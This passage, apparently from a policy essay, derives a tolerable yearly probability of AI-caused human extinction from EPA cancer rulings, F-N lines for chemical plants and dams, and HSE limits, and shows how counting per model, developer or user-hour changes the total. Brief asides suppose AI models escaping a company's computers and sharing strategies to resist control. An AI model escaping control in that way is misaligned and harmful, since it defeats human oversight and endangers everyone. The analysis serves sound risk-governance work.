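The upper line reaches 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> as expected deaths approach 250 a year, which could happen only if the whole country were exposed. For risks between the upper and lower lines, agencies mostly acted when saving a life cost less than $2 million.

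This finding only roughly means that agencies tolerated less individual risk in larger populations. In the 58 cases with figures for both, Travis and colleagues found no strong correlation between the number of people exposed and the likelihood of regulation. The pattern appeared when they used expected deaths, which combine the number of people with the risk to each. The EPA gave the low number of expected deaths as one reason for not regulating radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, despite a "relatively high risk" to the people most exposed.

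The evidence has limits. Almost a third of the estimates of total deaths came from multiplying the highest individual risk by the whole exposed population, which overstates the deaths. The researchers added 19 workplace decisions to fill in the part of the graph with high individual risks and few people, but regulators tend to accept more risk in workplaces. Nearly all the decisions on the final graph date from the 1980s, and before then agencies generally treated 10<sup>−6</sup> as negligible regardless of population size. The lines show the risks at which agencies chose to act, not how much risk remained afterwards. A later study by Travis and a colleague found that 70% of regulated carcinogens still posed a lifetime risk above 10<sup>−6</sup>, and 30% above 10<sup>−4</sup>, according to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*.

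Extending the pattern to extinction means going from about 230 million Americans, the largest population in the sample, to 8.3 billion people. The lower line is the better starting point, since it marks the risks that agencies were content to leave alone. There are three ways to continue it:

| Assumption beyond 230 million people | Tolerated lifetime risk | Resulting p per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk stays at 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
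| It keeps falling at the same rate | 1.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| It falls enough to hold expected deaths constant | 2.8 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 4.0 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |

The middle row is the least reliable. It assumes that the 10<sup>−4</sup> end of the line applies to a population of 9,700, the smallest among the 58 cases, and that the line runs straight on a powers-of-ten graph from there to the whole United States. The bottom row uses only the American end of the line, where a lifetime risk of 10<sup>−6</sup> for 230 million people means about 3.3 deaths a year. An annual extinction probability of 4.0 × 10<sup>−10</sup> gives the same expected deaths.

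All three rows come from decisions about scattered cancers, so none includes extra aversion to losing everyone at once. They support a limit below 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> but can't establish how far below.

### A cap of one case a year

Before settling on its benzene policy, the EPA asked for comments on four approaches. One would have capped total cancer cases, accepting a category of pollution sources only if it caused no more than one case a year. If we count each case as a death, the expected-deaths reading gives p = 1 / 8.3 billion, or 1.2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> a year.

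Few of the comments supported this approach, and the EPA did not adopt it. The agency kept the number of cases as one factor, without a fixed limit, because it thought no single measure gave enough information about health. So 1.2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> comes from a number that the EPA proposed and then rejected. The EPA did keep the reasoning behind the proposal, writing that even when the most exposed person's risk is low, the overall risk "may be unacceptable" if enough people are exposed. An analyst who uses only the 10<sup>−4</sup> figure leaves out that part of the policy.

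The proposed cap is about 120 times stricter than the individual-risk result of 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. For Kent's radioactive waste rule, the same switch from limiting individual risk to limiting total deaths made the limit 1.7 billion times stricter. The gap is smaller here because the proposed cap allows one death a year, while Kent's allows one in 200,000 years.

Scaling the EPA's cap to the world's population would turn it from a cap on total deaths into a limit on individual risk. One could argue for scaling it on the grounds that the EPA meant the cap for the United States. The world has about 25 times as many people, so it would be allowed 25 deaths a year, which gives 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. This fixes each person's yearly risk at one in 335 million, however large the population, and is stricter than the limit from the earlier individual-risk reading.

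## Derive a limit from societal-risk lines for major hazards

Cancer regulators accept less risk to each person when they expect more deaths in total, but they have no fixed rule for how much less. Several authorities that oversee chemical plants and dams do have one, called an F-N line. Extending their lines to 8.3 billion deaths gives a tolerable probability of extinction from 10<sup>−5</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> a year, or zero. The authorities designed these lines for accidents at single sites, so the answer depends mostly on how one extends them far beyond such accidents.

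### How a line is built and used

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, explains that an F-N line may have a cut-off as well as a height and slope. At a horizontal cut-off, the line turns flat, so the tolerated frequency stops falling as the number of deaths rises. With a vertical cut-off, the line drops straight down at a certain number of deaths.

To compare a plant with a line, engineers list the accidents it could have and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. They then add up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident, because F is the total frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The table shows these totals for an invented plant alongside the British criterion (at a slope of −1) and the Dutch one.

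| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of that many deaths or more | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas cloud | 500 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| Explosion | 50 | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Fire | 5 | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |

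At every size of accident, the plant's risk is below the British line but exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of 28 for the fire and 2,500 for the gas cloud.

Authorities use these comparisons mainly to decide what may be built where. In Hong Kong, a government committee checks hazardous plants and new housing near them against a pair of F-N lines and an individual risk limit of 10<sup>−5</sup> a year. Hung and Lee (2020), in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*, report that about 83,000 people lived with a risk above that limit in 1987 and none did by 2000. The government had moved oil and explosives depots away from the city and fitted water treatment works with equipment to absorb leaking chlorine.

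A project can lose its permit if its risk assessment leaves an accident off the curve. Assessors of a fuel depot for Hong Kong's airport judged the sudden loss of a whole tank of fuel to be extremely unlikely and did not calculate its risk. A neighbouring steel mill challenged the permit in court, and the Court of Final Appeal quashed it in 2006.

Dam engineers treat their line less strictly. At the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams in the western states, an estimate above the line strengthens the case for spending money on a dam but doesn't settle it. Engineers may leave a dam above the line if they give good reasons in writing.

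### Extending four criteria to 8.3 billion deaths

An accident with 8.3 billion or more deaths would kill everyone, so its tolerated frequency is p, and p = C / (8.3 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>a</sup>. If an authority gives only one point on its line, C is the frequency at that point times the number of deaths raised to the power a.

The British point comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major site as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live beside a cluster of oil and gas installations. After improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

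HSE gave one point and no slope, so the borrower has to supply one.

- At a slope of −1, C = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01, and p = 0.01 / (8.3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>.
- At a slope of −2, C = 1/5,000 × 50<sup>2</sup> = 0.5, and p = 0.5 / (6.9 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 7.3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>.

The first has better support. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed that the 50-death point lay on a line with a slope of −1 and that risks become broadly acceptable a hundred times below that line, which would give 1.2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

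The Dutch line for chemical plants and similar sites has a published slope and is given by F = 10<sup>−3</sup> / N<sup>2</sup>, so p = 10<sup>−3</sup> / (6.9 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 1.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. This is the strictest nonzero result among the four criteria, but the line isn't a legal limit. The Dutch public safety institute NIPV calls it an "orienting value". According to TU Delft, local authorities must justify risks both above and below it. The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 2024, gives them more discretion. It introduces "attention areas", zones where an accident could harm people even indoors, so that local authorities can weigh the danger themselves, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a government note to the Dutch senate.

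Hong Kong's line has a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths. In the December 2025 edition of its planning standards, the Hong Kong Planning Department says that the cut-off extends "down to a frequency of 1 in a billion years". Hung and Lee, who work for the city's environmental regulator, explain that officials regard anything rarer as "effectively non-credible". The published criterion therefore gives p = 10<sup>−9</sup>. People sometimes take the cut-off to mean that the government tolerates no accident above 1,000 deaths, which would make p zero, but that reading extends the line below the frequency at which the government ended it.

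Dam guidelines do the opposite and turn flat. The current guideline of the Bureau of Reclamation, from 2022, has three segments:

1. For failures that would kill up to ten people, the line is flat at 10<sup>−4</sup> a year.
2. From ten to 1,000 deaths it falls at a slope of −1, which keeps expected deaths at 10<sup>−3</sup> a year.
3. Beyond 1,000 deaths it is flat again, at 10<sup>−6</sup> a year.

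Extinction falls in the third segment, so p = 10<sup>−6</sup>. The second segment caps expected deaths at 10<sup>−3</sup>, but the Bureau deliberately dropped that cap for the third. Dividing the cap by the world population of 8.3 billion, which gives 1.2 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, therefore misapplies it.

According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) had a 1994 line for existing dams that turned flat at 10<sup>−6</sup>. In 2003 the committee raised that level to 10<sup>−5</sup> and set the line for new dams ten times lower. ANCOLD issued a newer edition of its guidelines in 2022, so anyone who uses these figures should give their date.

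| Criterion | Beyond its last point, the line | Resulting p per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, existing dams (2003) | stays flat | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 83,000 |
| Australia, new dams (2003) | stays flat | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 8,300 |
| Bureau of Reclamation | stays flat | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 8,300 |
| Hong Kong | stays at the foot of the cut-off | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 8.3 |
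| Britain | falls at −1 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.01 |
| Bureau of Reclamation, second segment extended | falls at −1 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 0.001 |
| Britain | falls at −2 | 7.3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| Netherlands | falls at −2 | 1.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Hong Kong, cut-off extended | drops without end | 0 | 0 |

### Why the answers spread so far

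The current American dam guideline and the Dutch line differ by about seventeen orders of magnitude at 8.3 billion deaths, which is everyone. At 1,000 deaths they differ by three, because the limit is 10<sup>−6</sup> a year under the American guideline and 10<sup>−9</sup> under the Dutch line. The other fourteen orders of magnitude arise between 1,000 and 8.3 billion deaths, a range in which no authority has had to make a decision.

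A line's slope affects the result much more than its height. At a slope of −2, the British and Dutch results differ by a factor of 500. Changing the slope of the British line from −1 to −2 lowers its result by a factor of 166 million, which is the world population divided by 50.

The authorities also limited the scope of their lines. HSE warned that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for other accidents, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. That makes it a weak guide to extinction, which is even further from the risks it was designed for. The Bureau of Reclamation says it makes no broader claims in its guidelines about "what level of risk society is or should be willing to accept".

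The reasons for the flat segments are also specific to dams. ANCOLD called its cut-offs "without precedent" and defended them as the lowest risks that engineers could realistically assure with the technology and estimation methods they had. Many Australian dams are old and poorly built, and ANCOLD thought that without the cut-offs, owners would have to abandon dams that benefit society. The Bureau of Reclamation's reason is that without a flat segment, dams with less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing would compete for money with dams that are far more likely to fail and easier to fix.

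Neither argument shows that a one-in-a-million chance of killing billions is tolerable, because the first is about what engineers can demonstrate and the second is about how to spend a fixed repair budget. The Bureau also expects its engineers to look harder for practicable improvements as the possible death toll rises, including along the flat segment.

New South Wales avoids the problem by not giving a number. Bureau of Reclamation staff report that the state's Dam Safety Committee had little confidence in any estimated probability below one in 100,000, and thought the loss of more than 1,000 lives would be seen as an international catastrophe. For existing dams that could kill more than 1,000 people but have a failure probability below one in a million, the committee reviews the risks, costs and benefits case by case. An AI regulator could do the same, but that would not give a value of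 p.

Like the British nuclear target for 100 or more deaths, the published points can still serve as upper limits. Hong Kong's point limits p to below 10<sup>−9</sup>. Britain's 50-death point limits it to below 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is too loose to be much use. Neither limit depends on an assumed slope, unlike every result below 10<sup>−9</sup> in the table.

The zero result has some support outside Hong Kong. In explaining why it doesn't rely on cost-benefit analysis alone, HSE wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". HSE didn't specify how many deaths would be too extreme. Taken literally, this principle would also forbid any activity with even a remote theoretical chance of ending humanity, including the particle collider that Kent discussed.

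### Evans and Verlander's objection

Some statisticians think F-N lines are a faulty test even for chemical plants. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

A plant fails the test if its curve crosses the line anywhere, so the verdict depends on the single worst point and ignores the rest of the curve. Suppose that the line is F = 1/N, and compare two invented plants:

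- The first has one possible accident, which kills 100 people and happens 0.011 times a year. The line allows 0.01, so the plant fails. Its expected deaths are 1.1 a year.
- The second has accidents that kill 100, 10 and 1 people, at 0.009, 0.081 and 0.81 times a year. Its curve is 10% below the line at each of those sizes, so it passes. Its expected deaths are 2.5 a year.

The test rejects the safer plant and accepts the one that kills more than twice as many people on average.

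The alleged inconsistency arises when two systems are judged together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with an example. They divide a system's accident frequency by the tolerated frequency at each accident size. The highest ratio is the system's score, so a score of 1 means "just tolerable".

1. System 1 has an accident that kills ten people 0.1 times a year. The line F = 1/N allows exactly 0.1, so it scores 1.
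2. System 2 has an accident that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year. The line allows exactly 0.01, so it also scores 1.
3. Together, the two systems should have the sum of their allowances, which is 2/N.
4. Accidents that kill ten or more now happen 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 times a year, and the combined allowance is 0.2. The score is 0.55. For 100 or more deaths it is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5.

Two systems that are each only just tolerable fall well within the limit when assessed as one, although neither has become safer. Both could have 80% more accidents and the pair would still pass. A limit on expected deaths doesn't have this flaw, because each system has one expected death a year and the pair has two.

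Evans and Verlander recommend minimising "expected disutility", the average harm from accidents. Adding up harms avoids the inconsistency, and a regulator can still use an exponent above 1 to give large accidents extra weight.

HSE has partly conceded the criticism. In 2001 it said the F-N method was "not without its drawbacks" but had proved helpful "in the absence of much else". In later guidance, it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, because researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight. The guidance gives the upper boundary as 75,000, without a unit. If the unit is deaths per million years, the figure matches the British line, because a site whose curve follows that line from one death to 1,000 has 0.075 expected deaths a year. Dividing 0.075 by 8.3 billion gives p = 9 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, about seven times looser than the result from the 50-death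 point alone.

Another reply is that regulators seldom use the lines as a pass-or-fail test. While the guidance was in force, HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reductions on societal grounds alone. The Bureau of Reclamation says its guidelines, taken out of context, are "merely lines on a drawing". This discretion lets regulators avoid absurd verdicts, but an AI limit that copies only the number would not include it.

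The objection changes little for extinction, which is a single event of a single size. An F-N line and a sum of weighted harms therefore give the same p if they start from the same accident. The inconsistency would matter if a regulator gave each AI developer its own F-N line, because two developers who each just met their line could be allowed more risk by merging.

### Extra weight for large accidents

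Arguments for a slope steeper than −1 usually start with public reaction. The Bureau of Reclamation observes that more than 100 people may die on American roads in a day without much notice, whereas a single airliner crash that kills as many is international news. Large accidents usually lead to legislation when they happen more often than society will tolerate. The New South Wales committee added that a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths might cost so much that the federal government would have to intervene.

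Dutch engineers gave the idea a mathematical form. Their advisory committee on flood defences (TAW) proposed a national criterion that limits both the expected deaths per year, E, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the deaths in a given year are likely to be from the average:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

Here k sets the degree of aversion, and the committee proposed k = 3. The factor β is larger for risks that people choose and benefit from, such as mountain climbing, and smaller for risks that others impose on them.

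For one rare accident with probability p and N deaths, E is pN and σ is about N√p. An accident that kills one person once in 100 years and an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years both have 0.01 expected deaths a year. But σ is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so with k = 3, E + kσ is 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second. (The formula in the TU Delft chapter makes σ about 0.1 for both, but the Dutch line follows only if σ is N√p.) Because σ dominates for rare disasters, the criterion in effect limits N√p, and therefore N<sup>2</sup>p, which gives the line a slope of −2.

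The chapter notes that β = 0.03, shared among 1,000 sites, reproduces the Dutch line for a single site. Applying the national criterion to extinction gives:

1. The allowance is 100 × 0.03 = 3.
2. For extinction, 3 × 8.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × √p = 3, so √p = 1.2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. (E is too small to affect the result.)
3. Squaring gives p = 1.5 × 10<sup>−20</sup>.

This limit is 1,000 times looser than the result from the line for one site. It also matches p better, because p covers all AI rather than one installation, though it applies a national allowance to the whole world. Without the σ term, the same allowance would give 3 / 8.3 billion = 3.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, so the risk aversion in that term makes the limit about 25 billion times stricter.

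Public reaction is a doubtful basis for such a large factor. The attention given to an air crash reflects how newsworthy it is, and 100 families lose someone whether the deaths happen together or separately. Any indirect harm can be counted separately, as Solomon and Nelson advised for reactors. Most of the official reasons also assume there will be survivors, such as voters who demand new laws, a government that pays for the recovery and a community that mourns. These reasons explain why an authority might fear one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 separate deaths, but they don't apply to extinction. The loss of future people is a reason that does apply, but no exponent measures that loss.

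### The British limits for one person

The same HSE document sets limits on individual risk, and these need no extension at all. On the individual-risk reading they give:

| British figure | What it marks | Resulting p per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 8.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 830,000 |
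| 1 in 100,000 | HSE advises against most new housing above this | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 83,000 |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below this | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 8,300 |

The loosest limit in common use, one in a thousand, comes from the first row. It is a poor choice for AI because it applies to people who are paid to do dangerous work, while most of the people killed in an extinction would have nothing to do with building AI. The limit for the public fits AI better because it covers people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

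Even that figure is the maximum allowed. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about one in 21,000 for construction workers and one in 389,000 for workers in services. For the public, the risk from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide averaged one in 1.5 million.

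The third row may suit AI better than the second. HSE applies a stricter standard to planned housing near a chemical plant than to existing housing, because refusing permission costs little compared with rebuilding a plant. ANCOLD's limits are likewise ten times stricter for new dams than for old ones. A model that nobody has trained yet resembles the planned housing, though a developer who has already spent billions on data centres might argue that refusal would be expensive.

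The individual limits for the public in Britain, Hong Kong and the Netherlands range only from 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup>, so these authorities agree far more closely about one person's risk than about large accidents. But none of them treats the individual limit as enough. HSE says that societal concerns often play a far greater role in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable, and mentions that gas accidents still cause concern even though the average risk is below one in a million. Under the TAW approach, engineers calculate an individual, a societal and an economic limit and can apply the strictest. For an event that kills billions, the societal limit is the strictest by far unless its line flattens.

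### A refinery engineer's comparison

Oil companies often use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against severity. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer places AI on such a grid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work on superintelligence, published the paper in December 2025. The engineer estimates that the highest risk well-run American refineries routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a one-in-10,000 chance per year of one death. That is about the average American's risk of dying in a car crash.

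The engineer then adds human extinction as the worst credible outcome of AI, with a likelihood of 5% to 10% taken from the median answers to a 2023 survey of AI experts. The original grid has no room for it, so the engineer draws a larger one. The engineer argues that a mature industry would halt operations immediately if it faced a risk of that size, but also lists reasons to treat the comparison with caution. The survey figure covers a whole field and is not a yearly risk from one project, and the comparison ignores both the benefits of AI and the lives of future people.

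We can derive a limit from the refinery figure, although the essay doesn't. If the figure means that each person may run a risk of one in 10,000, p is 10<sup>−4</sup>, the same as the British limit for the public. If it means that the refinery may cause one death every 10,000 years, p is 10<sup>−4</sup> / 8.3 billion, or 1.2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. A risk matrix is also less complete than an F-N curve. Each hazard gets its own square and, as TU Delft points out, users generally don't add up the hazards, so a refinery with hundreds of risks in acceptable squares could still be dangerous overall.

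## Choose the exposure unit: per year, per model, per developer or per hour of use

The precedents limit risk per reactor, site, flight-hour or person. Such a limit controls the total risk only if someone also counts the reactors or flights. A limit of one in a million per AI model permits far more risk of extinction than a limit of one in a million per year worldwide, because developers release many models each year.

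### Why other industries count per unit

The world has about 440 nuclear power reactors. If each exactly met the American target of 10<sup>−5</sup> large early releases per reactor-year, there would be one somewhere in the world about every 230 years. With twice as many reactors, there would be one about every 115 years, although every reactor would still meet the target.

Regulators can defend this because the harm grows with the activity and each accident is separate. A release from a reactor in Japan would not kill people living near a reactor in France, so building the Japanese reactor barely changes the French residents' risk. Doubling the number of reactors doubles the expected harm, but it also doubles the electricity produced, so the expected harm per unit of electricity stays the same. Airlines that double their flights can expect twice as many crashes, but each flight is as safe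 as before.

Extinction differs on both counts. Every AI system that could cause it puts the same 8.3 billion people at risk, so each person's risk is the total from all systems. Extinction can also happen only once, so the total probability can't keep growing in proportion to activity.

If a billion people each used AI for 100 hours a year, total use would be 10<sup>11</sup> user-hours. Applying aviation's 10<sup>−9</sup> limit to each user-hour would permit 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 100 extinctions a year. If each hour carried an independent risk at that limit, humanity's chance of surviving the year would be about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>.

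A limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight-hour on one failure condition allows 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> expected deaths an hour on an airliner carrying 150 people. The same limit on extinction per user-hour would allow 8.3 expected deaths for every hour that one person spends with a chatbot, because extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people. At 10<sup>11</sup> user-hours a year, keeping the worldwide probability of extinction at 10<sup>−6</sup> a year would require a limit of 10<sup>−17</sup> per user-hour, and the regulator would have to halve that limit whenever use doubled.

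Counting by use suits some harms from AI. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that bad health advice and damage to users' mental health are likely to increase with the number of users. These harms are separate events, like plane crashes. However, a dangerous model might escape from a company's computers before it has any customers. A limit per user-hour would also allow a model more total risk as it gained users.

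### Adding up the sources

Suppose that several sources could each cause extinction in a given year, with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on. If they are independent, the total is

p = 1 − Π(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)

The symbol Π means "multiply together". The formula multiplies each source's chance of not causing extinction, which gives the chance that none does, and subtracts the result from 1.

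A simpler rule is that p is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the sources are independent. An example with ten developers, each releasing five models a year, shows that the sum is also almost exact for small risks.

1. The world has 10 × 5 = 50 releases a year.
2. A worldwide limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> a year leaves 10<sup>−6</sup> / 50 = 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> for each release.
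3. A limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> per release permits up to 50 × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> worldwide, or one in 20,000 a year. The full formula gives 4.9999 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

"One in a million" therefore permits very different totals depending on the unit:

| One in a million per | Units in a year | Worldwide probability permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Year, for all AI | 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
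| Developer per year | 10 | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Model release | 50 | 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| User-hour | 10<sup>11</sup> | no limit at all |

For larger risks, the formula and the sum differ. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems. One of their examples is a chance of at most 10% a year "that an LLM enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) This wording leaves unclear whether the 10% covers all the world's models together or each one separately. If ten developers each adopted the 10% as their own tolerance, the sum would be 100%. The formula gives 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, still far above the 10% that society was supposed to accept.

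A limit per release must also state the period it covers. People may use a model for years, and a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it. The 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in the example must therefore cover the model's risk over its whole life. If it were a yearly limit on each model in use, and models stayed in use for three years, 150 models would be in use at once and the permitted total would be 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> a year.

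Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit companies' business cycle, but warn that a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon. A developer who considered only the first year after release would miss such an attack. Analysts can avoid this omission by counting the risk of extinction in the year when it would happen, provided that they include the risk from models released earlier.

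### What shared causes do to the sum

AI developers use similar methods, so their models could fail for the same reason. Suppose that all 50 models in the example rely on one safety technique, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being fatally flawed. If it is flawed, every model is deadly; otherwise none is. The total risk is then 10<sup>−6</sup>, although adding the models' separate risks gives 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

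The total probability lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all. Dividing a worldwide budget equally among 50 releases could therefore be up to 50 times too strict. But a regulator who relaxed the limits for this reason would need good evidence that the failures would occur together. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* accepts that shared technology makes a simple sum too high, but adds that more developers also increase competition, which may encourage each to take more risks.

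No single developer can remove a flaw in a method that the whole industry uses, so a regulator could reserve part of the risk budget for such flaws. Reserving half of 10<sup>−6</sup> would leave 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for everything else, or 10<sup>−8</sup> for each of the 50 releases.

Adding up the risks from individual models can underestimate the total risk because models can interact. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any one of them. Criminals might also combine two models with different strengths. Suppose two models are each assessed at a risk of 10<sup>−8</sup> when tested alone, but together they create a risk of 10<sup>−6</sup>. Adding the test results gives 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, which is 50 times too low. The sum is an upper limit only if each model's figure includes the harm it could cause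 together with other models.

The same difficulty arises inside a single AI system. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continually, writes a system's total risk budget as the sum of separate budgets for its datasets, hardware and models. This makes it easy to see which component is using up the budget. But a dataset may be harmless until a developer trains a powerful model on it, so its risk depends on the other components. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Modern AI does not divide so neatly into parts, and it may fail in ways its designers never listed.

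### Ways to divide a worldwide budget

A regulator who sets a worldwide limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> a year still has to decide how much of it each developer may use. Equal shares are the simplest choice, and ten developers would get 10<sup>−7</sup> each. But an eleventh developer would reduce everyone's share to 9.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, and a company could nearly double its allowance by splitting in two. The regulator also has to identify the developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that rules based on a developer's characteristics may overlook small companies that build influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

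Another option is to divide the budget by computing power. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to create a model, is fairly easy to measure. But the California report notes that it varies widely between kinds of model, that more efficient methods quickly make any threshold out of date, and that it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model.

Measures of capability and reach track the danger more closely. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a score that multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for how many users and other systems it can affect. A model trained with 100 units of compute would score 100 if both factors were 1, but only 10 if its autonomy factor were 0.5 and its reach factor were 0.2.

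If the regulator divided the budget of 10<sup>−6</sup> in proportion to compute, each model would get 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. If it divided the budget in proportion to the scores, the more dangerous model would get 9.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and the other 9 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Dividing by score would therefore reward a developer for making a model more autonomous, by giving it a larger share of the budget. The proposal avoids this by using the score to decide how many safeguards a model needs, much as banking rules require more capital from banks with riskier assets. It also sets a minimum value for reach, because otherwise a very capable model in a sealed test environment would count as almost free of risk.

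Under a first-come rule, each release would use part of the year's risk budget until none was left. This would cap the total risk, but developers would rush to release models in January, and a safer model ready in December might have to wait.

Dividing the tolerable risk equally among developers is probably the best starting point, since a developer can't get a larger share by building larger or more capable models. A regulator would have to treat companies under common ownership as one developer and keep a reserve for newcomers. Any division also needs an authority that can refuse a release once a share is used up, and no authority has that power worldwide.

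### A yearly risk or a single transition

A risk of 10<sup>−6</sup> a year for a century adds up to almost exactly 10<sup>−4</sup>, so someone who accepts the yearly risk for that long is accepting the same total risk as a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000.

The single gamble may describe AI better if most of the risk falls in one transition, when developers first build systems more capable than people. A yearly limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> would forbid a transition with a 10<sup>−4</sup> risk in one year, even if the risk afterwards were zero. An analyst who expects such a transition could set one limit for the whole transition and a separate limit for the risk afterwards.

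The two patterns have the same total risk over a century but affect people differently. Someone with 40 years left to live faces the full 10<sup>−4</sup> if the transition happens now, but only 4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> from the yearly risk. The transition is better for people born later, because the danger has passed before they are born. The difference is much larger over longer periods. If a yearly risk of 10<sup>−6</sup> never ended, humanity would survive for an average of a million years, far short of the billion that Kent assumed when he counted future lives.

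A one-off allowance is also easy to abuse, because a developer can describe every new model as the exception. The LessWrong post *how reasonable is taking extinction risk* raises the concern that people who are open to arguments for one such gamble will be persuaded again and again. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5 to that of a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car (Häggström (2025)). Most passengers would refuse even once. A driver who made the jump every week would have a 41% chance of a fatal crash within a year, and a civilisation that took a 1% risk of extinction every year would have an even chance of lasting 69 years.

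### One in 10,000 for each new GPT

The choice of unit matters a great deal for a tolerance like the one Joseph Miller proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Miller had written in support of protests to pause AI, and before GPT-5 was released, another user asked him what level of risk would make it acceptable to resume development. He answered that, given AI's benefits, he would accept about a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model. That was also roughly his guess for the risk from GPT-5, and he said he would be content if OpenAI released that model and the world then paused.

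Another commenter called this "wild". A one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. A third person replied that such totals are little help when AI might also reduce other extinction risks, because the numbers are then enormous on both sides. Neither objected to the unit, but the yearly risk that Miller's answer permits depends heavily on how many models there are.

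| How to read the proposal | Resulting p per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, then a pause, averaged over a century | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| One new GPT every 29 months, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| One new GPT a year | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 50 comparable releases a year from all developers | 5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |

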